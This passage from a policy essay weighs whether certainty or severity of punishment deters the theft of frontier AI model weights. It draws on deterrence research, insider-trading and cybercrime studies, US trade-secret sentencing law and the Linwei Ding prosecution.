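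### The best case for longer sentences

On 1 August 2006, Italy released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, by suspending up to the last three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the suspended part of the old sentence. Two people with identical original sentences could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime simply because one had entered prison earlier.

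Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova compared such people over the next seven months. Roodman reports that each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5 per cent. For the average suspension of fourteen and a half months, the reduction was 2.3 points, or a fifth of the risk. The researchers calculated an elasticity of −0.74, about six times the California figure.

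Something other than deterrence could explain this result. A prisoner who faced one more month for reoffending had also served one month less, and time in prison may itself make people more likely to offend, by putting them among criminals or making it harder to find work. If that explained the whole effect, Roodman calculates, the elasticity of later crime with respect to time served would be +0.48, and the study would contain no evidence of deterrence. He still thinks deterrence explains much of the result, which seems reasonable. The threat in Italy was personal and definite, and every released prisoner had reason to know about it. The original sentences averaged a little over three years, so each extra month may also have deterred more than each month of California's extra decades.

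American laws that add years to a sentence for using a gun offer another test. A robber usually goes to prison even without the added years, so for the first few years the law can reduce crime only by deterring people. David Abrams studied about 500 police jurisdictions and found that gun robberies fell by 14.8 per cent within two years of such a law and by 17.9 per cent within three. Gun assaults hardly changed, and crime also hardly changed after laws that set minimum sentences. Like Helland and Tabarrok, he inferred an elasticity of about −0.1.

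Roodman rebuilt Abrams's data and reran the analysis. Police forces report crimes to the FBI voluntarily, and a zero in the files can mean either no crimes or no report. New York's count of gun robberies, for instance, dropped from 251 in May 2002 to zero in June and stayed at zero. When Roodman treated doubtful zeros as missing and included smaller jurisdictions, he no longer found a clear drop in gun robberies after the gun laws, and in some versions they rose.

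He also reran the California study. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests, 7.6 on average against 8.5, so they may simply have been less prone to crime. Nearly all of the fall was in drug arrests, which were 31 per cent lower, while arrests for the major violent and property crimes were only 0.3 per cent lower. If the law did deter some drug dealers, others probably took over their customers.

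These criticisms weaken the case for severity but do not prove that it has no effect. The 0.3 per cent figure has a standard error of ten percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer major crimes to a fifth more, a range that includes Helland and Tabarrok's original 15 per cent. Roodman was also working for an organisation that funded campaigns to reduce imprisonment. He acknowledges this and also sets out the opposing case, which still gives longer sentences only a small deterrent effect, with an elasticity of −0.1.

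City-level studies have not shown that three-strikes laws deter crime. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, followed 188 large American cities from 1980 to 2000 and found that these laws were associated with higher homicide rates. This may be because some offenders facing life in prison kill to avoid arrest. But the states that passed the laws may also have differed in other ways, so I would not put much weight on the increase.

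### When certainty disappoints

Some programmes that made punishment more certain have also failed. The best known, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), was successful at first. Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, set it up after noticing that people on probation could fail or miss as many as ten drug tests before anyone told the court. Under HOPE, every violation quickly led to a short stay in jail. Participants rang a hotline each morning to learn whether they had to take a test that day.

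Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman randomly assigned 330 of 493 people to HOPE and the rest to ordinary probation. Roodman reports that after a year, 21 per cent of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, against 47 per cent of the comparison group. The HOPE group also spent about half as many days behind bars, although the programme was quicker to jail them. After 76 months the gap in arrests had narrowed to 42 per cent against 47 per cent, perhaps partly because a third of the comparison group had by then joined HOPE.

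The US Justice Department then paid for trials elsewhere. Among about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, 40 per cent of those in HOPE-style programmes were arrested within 650 days, against 44 per cent of those on ordinary probation. Convictions were no lower. In a similar trial in Delaware, the corresponding arrest rates at 18 months were 53 and 56 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

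Most sites punished violations reliably and fairly fast, so poor execution doesn't obviously explain the disappointing results. Kleiman blamed a rigid design that ignored local conditions. Alm replied that the sites had departed from his model, which also relied on treatment and rewards. Roodman observes that if Alm is right, and swift and certain punishment achieves little without such help, then deterrence is weaker than the Hawaiian results suggested. The trials give reason not to assume that any increase in certainty will work, particularly for people with addictions.

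### What people believe about the risk

A penalty can deter only people who have some idea that it exists. Tyler notes that the perceived risk of punishment often differs greatly from the actual risk, and that behaviour follows the perceived risk. Researchers on *perceptual deterrence* therefore ask people how likely they think punishment is, and compare the answers with what they have done or say they would do. Nagin finds that people who think punishment is more likely report less offending. Such surveys can't fully establish causation, because people who often break the law without being caught learn that the risk is low.

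The National Institute of Justice gives offenders' ignorance of specific penalties as one reason why harsher ones have little effect. Apel, however, writes in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* that people know roughly what punishments the law allows and respond to changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. Certainty has a practical advantage because people can see enforcement, such as a roadblock, whereas those who aren't lawyers may not know about a longer maximum sentence until a court imposes it.

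People's beliefs about the risk of being caught can also return to their earlier level. In October 1967, Britain made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood, and the new law received great publicity. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped noticeably, but most of that improvement disappeared within a few years. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman reviews, suggested that drivers had at first overestimated the risk of being caught and then learned that it was lower than they had thought. In 1970, the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven.

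Successful offenders learn in the same way. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) stresses that people experience avoiding punishment as well as receiving it. Suppose a thief puts the risk of arrest at one in five, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen five thefts and one arrest. After five more thefts without an arrest, they would put the risk at one in ten. A government that announces better detection but rarely catches anyone may therefore deter thieves for only a few years.

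### How far the evidence reaches

Reviewers have agreed for decades that lengthening already long sentences deters little crime, and this is among the best-supported findings in the field. Von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues (1999), in *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity*, found that crime rates fell as punishment became more certain but were much less strongly linked to its severity. The newer studies of teenagers in Florida, armed offenders in Richmond and repeat offenders in California reach a similar result.

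It is less clear how much a short sentence deters, or beyond what length more time adds little deterrence. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where sentences are unusually long. Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that prisoners there served more than 30 months on average around 2001, compared with about eight in Western Europe and under five in Sweden. An extra year could deter more where the usual sentence is a few months, which would be consistent with the Italian results.

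Researchers also disagree about how strongly to state the case against severity. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Do harsher punishments make society safer?*, the criminologist Malouke Kuiper says that years of research have turned up no evidence that harsher punishments reduce crime. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, a more cautious 2025 review by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, identifies thirteen ways in which punishment can affect offending, five that reduce it and eight that increase it, and finds the evidence on many of them mixed and inconclusive. When a study finds no overall effect, punishment may therefore have deterred some offending while increasing it in other ways.

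The evidence that certainty of apprehension deters crime is stronger, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the setting, from Denmark's DNA register to the failed replications of HOPE. The evidence also comes from a particular kind of offender. People in prison are disproportionately young and male, and 41 per cent of American prisoners in 1997 had not finished high school, against 18 per cent of the general population. Few of them had a well-paid career to lose, and most of the crimes in these studies had a victim who knew something had happened.

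## Does the finding hold for skilled people who steal information?

Someone able to steal a frontier model's weights is likely to be older, better educated and better paid than the street offenders in most deterrence research, and is likely to have thought about the theft for longer. Some of these differences should strengthen the deterrent effect of a long sentence, and others should weaken it. The closest evidence comes from other offences that involve misusing information, copying it or attacking computers.

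### How a weight thief differs from a burglar

A burglar may choose a house within minutes, but an engineer who wants to copy a model has to work out how to move several terabytes unnoticed and who might want them, which leaves plenty of time to consider the risk of prison. Planning should therefore make both the chance of being caught and the length of the sentence matter more to the decision. It also helps the thief avoid detection, so the people who take the risk most seriously may also be the hardest to catch.

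Insiders probably judge the risk more accurately too. Someone who works alongside a company's security staff has a fair idea of what they monitor, so the company would gain little by exaggerating its monitoring. If it improves its monitoring, the people it most needs to deter should soon find out.

Lengthening a sentence adds proportionally more to the expected punishment if an engineer is patient, but less if the engineer has a good career to lose, and the two effects can cancel out. In the earlier illustration, neither thief had a career to lose, and doubling a ten-year sentence added 37 per cent to the expected punishment for the impatient thief and 82 per cent for the patient one (*r* = 0.02). If losing a career would also hurt the patient thief as much as ten years in prison (*K* = 10), the increase falls to 39 per cent. Patient people also care more about earnings they would lose decades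 from now, so *K* probably rises with patience, and the true figure for the engineer may be lower.

The larger the prize, the larger the expected punishment needed to outweigh it. This alone favours neither certainty nor severity. But if thieves discount the future, each additional year in prison matters less to them than the one before, which limits the total burden of even a very long sentence. When the prize is large and the chance of being caught is small, even a life sentence may not be enough to deter them.

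A small increase in certainty may not be enough either. Tyler cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk of punishment below about 30 per cent has little or no effect. If that held for people who steal model weights, raising the chance of capture from 2 to 4 per cent would achieve almost nothing. But the figure comes from general research on crime, and a cautious professional may react to a much smaller risk.

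According to Tyler, deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. Most people who steal weights would want money or an advantage, but an employee who believes that everyone should have the model might be willing to go to prison for that belief. Tyler also finds that people are influenced more by whether they see an authority as legitimate than by fear of punishment, so such an employee may respond better to fair treatment than to threats.

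Street thieves also learn about the risk of punishment by offending repeatedly. Someone who steals model weights may do so only once and would have to judge the risk from what happens to others, so publicity about other cases could matter a great deal.

### Insider trading

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public does not have. It resembles weight theft by an insider because the offender often has authorised access to the information and a well-paid job, and the owner still has the information afterwards.

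A 1984 US law let the government seek penalties of up to three times an insider trader's profit, and a 1988 law raised the maximum prison term from five years to ten. In a 1992 study, the economist Nejat Seyhun compared corporate insiders' trading in three periods between 1975 and 1989, each with different sanctions. He found that tougher sanctions had little effect on how much insiders traded or earned, and the volume of their trading even rose as statutory penalties did. Trading just before merger and earnings announcements fell substantially, but he credited court rulings for this rather than the new statutes.

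The study is better evidence against a large effect of severity than for any particular effect of court rulings, because the rulings, the statutes and tougher enforcement all came within a few years. It also relied on trades that executives had reported to the regulator, and someone trading on a merger tip through a cousin's account would not report it. Seyhun and the law professor Cindy Schipani later argued, according to DBusiness' *U-M Report*, that higher penalties do not deter when it is unclear what counts as illegal insider trading. Someone who copied a company's entire model could hardly claim to be unsure whether it was illegal, so severity could deter weight theft somewhat better than it deters insider trading.

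A comparison between countries separates the effect of a law from the effect of its enforcement more clearly. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. They measured the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding a country's shares, which should be higher when investors fear trading against insiders. The cost of equity did not change when a country passed its law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution.

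Legislators face a similar choice over AI theft, because a new statute changes the punishment on paper, while a first prosecution shows that someone may actually receive it. However, the cost of equity is only an indirect sign of what insiders do, and a country that starts to prosecute may be improving its markets in other ways. In *When No Law is Better than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) later found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider trading law but did not enforce it, possibly because the ban restrained scrupulous traders and left more profit for the rest.

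Once a country does enforce its insider trading law, more enforcement seems to increase deterrence. Trading on a leaked announcement tends to move the share price before the news is public, which economists call the *run-up*. Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Enforcement Intensity*, found a smaller run-up before takeover bids and earnings announcements when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had more resources. They also found that illegal trades in the SEC's civil cases from 2003 to 2011 moved prices much less than in the 1980s, which suggests that traders had become more cautious. A bigger budget should make detection more likely, but it could also pay for tougher prosecutions, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

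### What cautious insiders do

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, show how individual offenders respond to changes in legal risk. They studied more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations between 1995 and 2018, and used two events that changed the risk for some traders but not others. The first was a 2014 federal appeals court ruling, *United States v. Newman*, which made it harder to convict people who traded on second-hand tips. Those people then traded more, by about 31 per cent of a standard deviation. The second was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan who became known for pursuing insider trading aggressively. During his tenure, a standardised measure of insiders' share of trading in his district fell by 67 per cent.

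Both events changed what was likely to happen after an illegal trade was detected, without making detection easier or harder. Studies of street crime contain little evidence on those later stages. Unlike most burglars, insiders apparently pay attention to appeal rulings and prosecutors' reputations. For someone who steals model weights, the certainty of being convicted may therefore matter as well as the certainty of being caught.

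Kacperczyk and Pagnotta could study only people the SEC had investigated. They argue that this makes their estimates too low, because people who ignore legal risk are more likely to get caught and so appear too often in the data. Their argument seems plausible, but it depends on a model of how the SEC finds suspects.

Their results are less encouraging when the information is very valuable. The average merger tip in their data preceded a 49 per cent change in the share price, and insiders in Manhattan acted on more valuable tips after Bharara's appointment. *Becker Meets Kyle*, an earlier version of the work, concluded that higher expected penalties lead insiders to concentrate on fewer but more valuable pieces of information. Greater legal risk therefore deters people from small opportunities first, and the weights of a leading model would be among the largest opportunities.

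An insider trader can also respond to a greater risk by buying fewer shares. Someone stealing model weights has less room to scale back, because half of a model's weights are nearly useless. Some thieves would settle for a few confidential documents, but anyone who still wanted the model would have to take all of it. A modest increase in risk could therefore have no effect on a determined thief, while a larger increase could stop the theft altogether.

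### Signs that severity can matter

Some of the insider trading research does find an effect of tougher sanctions. *Short memories?* (2020) tests whether information leaked less after the SEC took action. Its data cover quarterly earnings announcements by S&P 500 companies from 1995 to 2015 (*How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage*, 2020). Enforcement reduced leakage immediately, and the effect was larger after a long period without enforcement. When the SEC escalated its sanctions, insiders' behaviour changed for about 24 months.

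*The factors affecting illegal insider trading in firms with violations of GAAP* (2016) examines companies that broke US accounting rules, whose executives had good reason to sell their shares before anyone found out. A ten-percentage-point rise in the probability of SEC enforcement was associated with over $19 million less in net share sales by insiders. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added criminal penalties, SEC enforcement had a stronger deterrent effect, but private lawsuits did not. This is what one would expect if deterrence depends on certainty multiplied by severity.

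These results are a reason not to dismiss severity as a deterrent for educated offenders. They don't show that a longer maximum sentence would deter them without enforcement, because insiders learned about the SEC's tougher sanctions by watching it punish people. Sarbanes-Oxley also made executives personally responsible for more of what their companies did, so its criminal penalties may not explain the whole change.

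Enforcement against one insider does not always deter others. In *The Deterrent Effect of Insider Trading Enforcement Actions*, Davidson and Pirinsky (2022) found that insiders with ties to several companies earned less from trading in the others after an enforcement action at one of them than insiders without that experience. But ProMarket describes research in which insiders at similar companies traded more opportunistically after the SEC announced an action against someone else in their industry. Perhaps seeing a colleague investigated frightens insiders, while reading about a competitor's penalty can make the risk seem smaller than they expected. If so, prosecuting someone for stealing weights might deter the thief's former colleagues more than engineers at other companies.

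### Companies that break the law

A rival company that steals weights, or encourages a new employee to bring them, commits a corporate crime. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews research on offences that companies, or employees acting for them, commit for the company's benefit. It excludes crimes committed mainly for personal gain, so it covers rival companies better than insiders who sell a model for their own profit.

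The review found 265 eligible studies and combined their results separately by measure, unit of analysis and study design. Of the 25 average effects calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four concerned punishment alone. For offending by individuals, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and compliance was 0.03 across eleven results (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.14). For companies it was 0.08 across ten results (−0.02 to 0.18), and even the upper limits of these two intervals would be modest effects.

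The significant results came from regulatory policy, such as inspections, and from combinations of measures. Inspections make discovery more likely, so a deterrent effect would support certainty, but the evidence for one is inconsistent. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found that regulatory policy had a large deterrent effect, while eighteen correlations pointed slightly in the opposite direction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), an update that used 80 effects from 58 studies, reached much the same result. Regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and the effect was not significant in every kind of study.

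The evidence is too limited to conclude that punishment does not deter companies. Many of the averages are based on fewer than ten results, and the offences range from price-fixing to pollution. The review also groups certainty and severity together under punitive sanctions, so it can't show which matters more. Still, studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrent effects, which gives no reason to expect better research to find a large effect.

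A company might fear exposure more than a fine. Gupta, Patel and Sane (2026), in *Market Reaction to Insider Trading*, cite earlier research in which SEC enforcement caused an abnormal fall of 0.5 per cent in a company's share price, and British research in which the loss of reputation far exceeded the official penalty. If that were generally true, informal sanctions would provide most of the deterrence, and the certainty of being caught would matter much more than the size of the fine.

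Published studies appear to overstate these losses. Researchers and journals prefer striking results, so small effects may never appear in print (*publication bias*). De Batz and Kočenda (2024), in *Financial crime and punishment*, collected 480 estimates from 111 studies of how share prices change when a company's financial crime becomes public. They concluded that published estimates overstated the fall more than threefold. In an earlier version of the analysis (2020), they found that a statistically significant fall remained after correcting for publication bias.

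A rival company considering theft may therefore have less to fear from exposure than most studies imply. This weakens the argument for certainty over severity, but only for companies, since a small fall in the share price isn't evidence of what happens to the career of the employee who took the files. De Batz and Kočenda also found that allegations led to particularly severe market reactions. Investors evidently react before a verdict, so any reputational penalty can come long before a court imposes one.

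### Copying music in Sweden

File sharing is a much less serious offence than weight theft, but in both cases the offender makes a perfect copy and the owner keeps the original. In April 2009, Sweden brought in a law that let copyright holders obtain the identities of suspected file-sharers. Before then, a record company might see that someone was sharing its music but be unable to find out who. The law addressed attribution, one of the main obstacles to punishing a weight thief.

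In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, where the rules had not changed. If internet traffic fell only in Sweden, the law was probably the cause. They estimated that it reduced traffic by 16 per cent and increased music sales by 36 per cent during the first six months. According to TorrentFreak (2014), traffic began to fall on the day the law took effect, before anyone could have been punished under it.

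After six months the effect had almost disappeared. Adermon and Liang blame weak enforcement, since the few cases that reached the courts moved slowly. TorrentFreak reports that only a handful of file-sharers faced justice in the first few years, while hundreds of thousands took steps to get around the law. But digital music sales stayed higher, perhaps because some people had become used to paying. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), an earlier version of the study, found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

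The pattern resembles that of Britain's drink-driving law. Even a few months of deterrence would have some value for AI companies, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated. But the companies keep producing new models, and an announcement that deterred theft of this year's models would do little to protect next year's unless thieves had seen somebody caught in the meantime.

### Attacks for hire

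A *denial-of-service attack* floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called *booters* sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers trying to disconnect opponents from online games. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) tested how court sentences, website closures and police advertisements affected the number of attacks.

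The researchers counted attacks using decoy computers that attackers unknowingly used, and checked the counts against the booters' own published totals. They then modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and the time of year, and looked for periods when the number fell well below the prediction. Five such periods coincided with widely known events.

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
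|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British sentence for work on the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US sentence over the Mirai attack network, alongside other disruptions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

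Sentencing had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Attacks fell after the vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, and after the Mirai defendant received community service, six months of home confinement and an order to pay $8.6 million. They did not fall significantly after a British court sentenced the 19-year-old operator of another booter to two years in custody in April 2017. These cases don't support the view that harsher sentences deter more, but there are too few of them to rule out coincidence, particularly as Collier and colleagues found the falls first and then looked for events to explain them.

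The cheapest measure, advertising, may have worked best. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

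Collier and colleagues doubt that the advertisements worked through classical deterrence, in which people weigh up a punishment. Many customers thought that using a booter was more or less legal, and learned from the advertisements that it was not. An engineer who copies a company's weights is likely to know already that this is illegal, so a similar campaign would probably achieve less.

Closing websites also reduces attacks even if it deters no one, because customers can't use a service that no longer works. This effect is hard to separate from deterrence, but either way the reduction was temporary. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) independently examined internet traffic around the FBI operation of December 2018 in *DDoS Hide & Seek* and also found only a temporary reduction.

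The police later tried again on a larger scale. They seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023, arrested several suspected operators and set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the first round reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks at most, and part of that drop may have been the usual dip around Christmas. The second round had almost no effect on attacks, and every booter it closed returned, typically within two days.

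The campaign did discourage some people. Of the 48 booters closed in the first round, 23 never came back, and one operator described the income as risky and unsustainable. People on hacking forums seemed more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, when they mostly mocked the British police for lacking skill. The booters that returned had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks still recovered, presumably because other suppliers or methods had taken over. Arrests and closures may therefore deter the less committed people in a criminal market without reducing the crime much.

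### How closely each case fits

| Case | Type of weight thief it resembles | Fit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | Insider | Fairly good | Exchanges keep a record of every trade for investigators to search |
| Corporate crime | Rival company | Moderate | Very varied offences, with certainty and severity mixed together |
| File sharing | Anyone who copies weights | Good for the act, poor for the offender | Small gains and very many offenders |
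| Attacks for hire | Criminal group | Weak to moderate | Young customers, and attacks that victims notice at once |

The evidence on insider trading deserves the most weight, because it involves people with careers to lose who abuse their employer's trust for a large gain. Enforcement appears to deter them more than unenforced statutes do, but severity may matter more than it does for street crime. The booter studies are a better guide to a criminal group's customers and helpers than to the skilled intruders who would break into an AI company. None of the four cases involves offenders comparable to an intelligence service.

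These studies also all concern offences that can be counted, at least roughly. An insider trader knows that the suspicious trade will stay on record for years, while a weight thief may reasonably hope that nobody will ever investigate. None of the studies examines criminal trade-secret law, which prosecutors used to convict Linwei Ding and would probably use against an insider who stole weights.

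## What punishment does such a thief face, on paper and in court?

US prosecutors would most likely charge an insider who copied a model's weights under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets of every kind. The Act's two offences carry maximum prison terms of ten and fifteen years. Several recent defendants received much less, and the best-known AI case ended in a sentence of just under a year.

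### The offences and their maximum penalties

Under the Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. The weights of a closed frontier model should meet this test, while those of a freely downloadable model would not. A defendant can contest the second condition. Linwei Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected its documents properly, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). This argument would be weaker against a developer that gives only a few people access to its weights.

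A thief who sells weights to a private competitor commits *theft of trade secrets* (18 U.S.C. 1832), which means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the owner will be harmed. One who takes them for a foreign intelligence service commits *economic espionage* (18 U.S.C. 1831), which means taking a secret while knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), each count of theft carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each count of espionage up to 15 years and a $5 million fine. An employee who published the weights on principle would be harder to prosecute for theft, because prosecutors would have to show that the employee meant somebody else to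 benefit economically.

An outsider who broke into the developer's network would also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030). Copying information from a computer without authorisation carries up to five years in prison for a first offence if the thief acted for financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000. The law fits insiders poorly because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are entitled to open a file do not break it by using the file for a forbidden purpose. An engineer whose job includes handling weights might not violate the law by copying them, but one who borrows a colleague's password to reach them probably does.

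### How the value taken becomes a recommended sentence

Federal judges begin with the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines, which give each offence a number called its *offence level*. A table converts the level into a range of months in prison. Theft of a trade secret starts at level 6, and the judge adds levels according to the financial loss. The 2025 guidelines give the following ranges for a first-time offender with no other adjustments.

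| Loss | Levels added | Offence level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0–6 months |
| $1 million | 14 | 20 | 33–41 months |
| $78 million (the reported cost of training GPT-4) | 24 | 30 | 97–121 months |
| $1 billion | 30 | 36 | 188–235 months |

The offense level also rises by two if the thief knows the secret will leave the country, and by four if the thief knows the theft will benefit a foreign government. A guilty plea usually lowers it by two or three. One count of theft carries at most ten years, whatever the table recommends, but a judge can make the sentences on several counts run one after another.

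The recommended sentence for stealing model weights depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as the loss. The guidelines use the actual loss or the loss the offender intended, whichever is larger. A developer that still has its model might struggle to show that it lost any customers because of the theft. But the guidelines also allow the judge to estimate the loss from what the secret cost to develop, which is enormous for a frontier model. The recommended sentence for the same theft could therefore be a few months or more than eight years.

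Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They argued that the proper range was zero to six months, the lowest in the table, because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding intended any financial harm. Someone who had copied weights but not yet used them could make much the same argument.

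Judges may also sentence outside the recommended range, because the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A judge must still consider them, along with the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's history and the need to deter others, and should impose a sentence no longer than necessary for these purposes. A judge can go far below the range if they think a huge loss figure overstates the wrong, or above it if they think a small figure understates it.

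### How Google found out about Linwei Ding

Ding took documents about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, but he did not take any weights. He is still the closest real example of the insider described at the start, because he had authorised access, a good salary and ambitions elsewhere.

The Wire China describes in detail what Ding did. He joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and began to upload Google's documents. The next month Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,000 a month. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and sent them to a personal account. Copying and pasting removed the names of authors and folders, which Google's monitoring software used to recognise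 sensitive material. Over about a year he uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

Ding later left Rongshu and founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, while Google was still paying him. To get into a Chinese programme for start-ups, he named a Google vice president as a referee. Prosecutors said he had created the referee's email account himself and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled telephone call.

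Google missed several chances to catch Ding. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China looking for investors, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Meanwhile an intern was swiping Ding's badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office. His laptop's internet address showed that he was in China, but nobody flagged the mismatch. Google's staff explained at the trial that one of their logging systems captures about three trillion data points a day.

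At the end of December, someone outside the company told Google about a presentation Ding had given in Beijing the month before. In one slide, he described his team as the developers of Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Google cut off his access within an hour, and its investigators then found the uploads in his activity logs. The company went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his house the next day, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

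The decisive clue to Ding's theft came from outside Google, some 19 months after the first upload, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is right only in a narrow sense to credit Google with detecting it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that other thieves had behaved in similar ways but less blatantly. Ding's capture is therefore little guide to how likely a more discreet thief is to be caught.

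### From 175 years to a year less a day

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they increased this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. At his trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and a defence expert doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

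The Washington Times (2026) gave Ding's maximum sentence as 70 years for the thefts and 105 for the espionage, which adds up to 175. He would have faced that only if the judge had imposed the maximum on every count and ordered the terms served one after another. Judges usually let such sentences run at the same time, so 15 years was a more realistic ceiling. Splitting the same documents into more categories would have raised the 175-year total without making Ding's conduct any worse.

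The espionage convictions were later overturned. Before the trial, Courthouse News reported, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Prosecutors still had to prove that when Ding took the secrets, he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Their best evidence was his dealings with state-linked organisations in the autumn of 2023, but the uploads had ended that spring.

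According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Judge Chhabria found it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's earlier intention from his later conduct. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022. They also relied on his December 2023 download of the files from his personal account to his own computer, but the judge said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft.

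In June, Chhabria rejected other challenges to the verdict, including a claim, listed in Law360's *USA v. Ding*, that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), the lawyers Adams and Brown conclude from the ruling that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

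The higher maximum may therefore be hard to use against many of the people it is meant for. A disorganised thief may not have settled on a buyer when copying the files, and a professional working for an intelligence service will try to leave no record of the connection. The extra five years are a realistic threat mainly to thieves whose links to a foreign state began before the theft and left evidence.

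Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a prison term of one year less a day, two years of supervised release and restitution of nearly $190,000. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count. The prison term is about a tenth of the maximum for a single count of theft and about 0.6 per cent of the 175 years cited in headlines.

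Ding's sentence is one day short of a year, and that day may matter more to him than it seems to. US immigration law can treat theft as an *aggravated felony*, which makes deportation very hard to avoid, if the sentence is at least a year. That may be why the judge stopped just short of one, though other parts of immigration law could still end Ding's right to live in the country. Because deportation, an informal sanction, can depend partly on the sentence, the difference between eleven months and twelve could matter more to a foreign engineer than the difference between four years and five.

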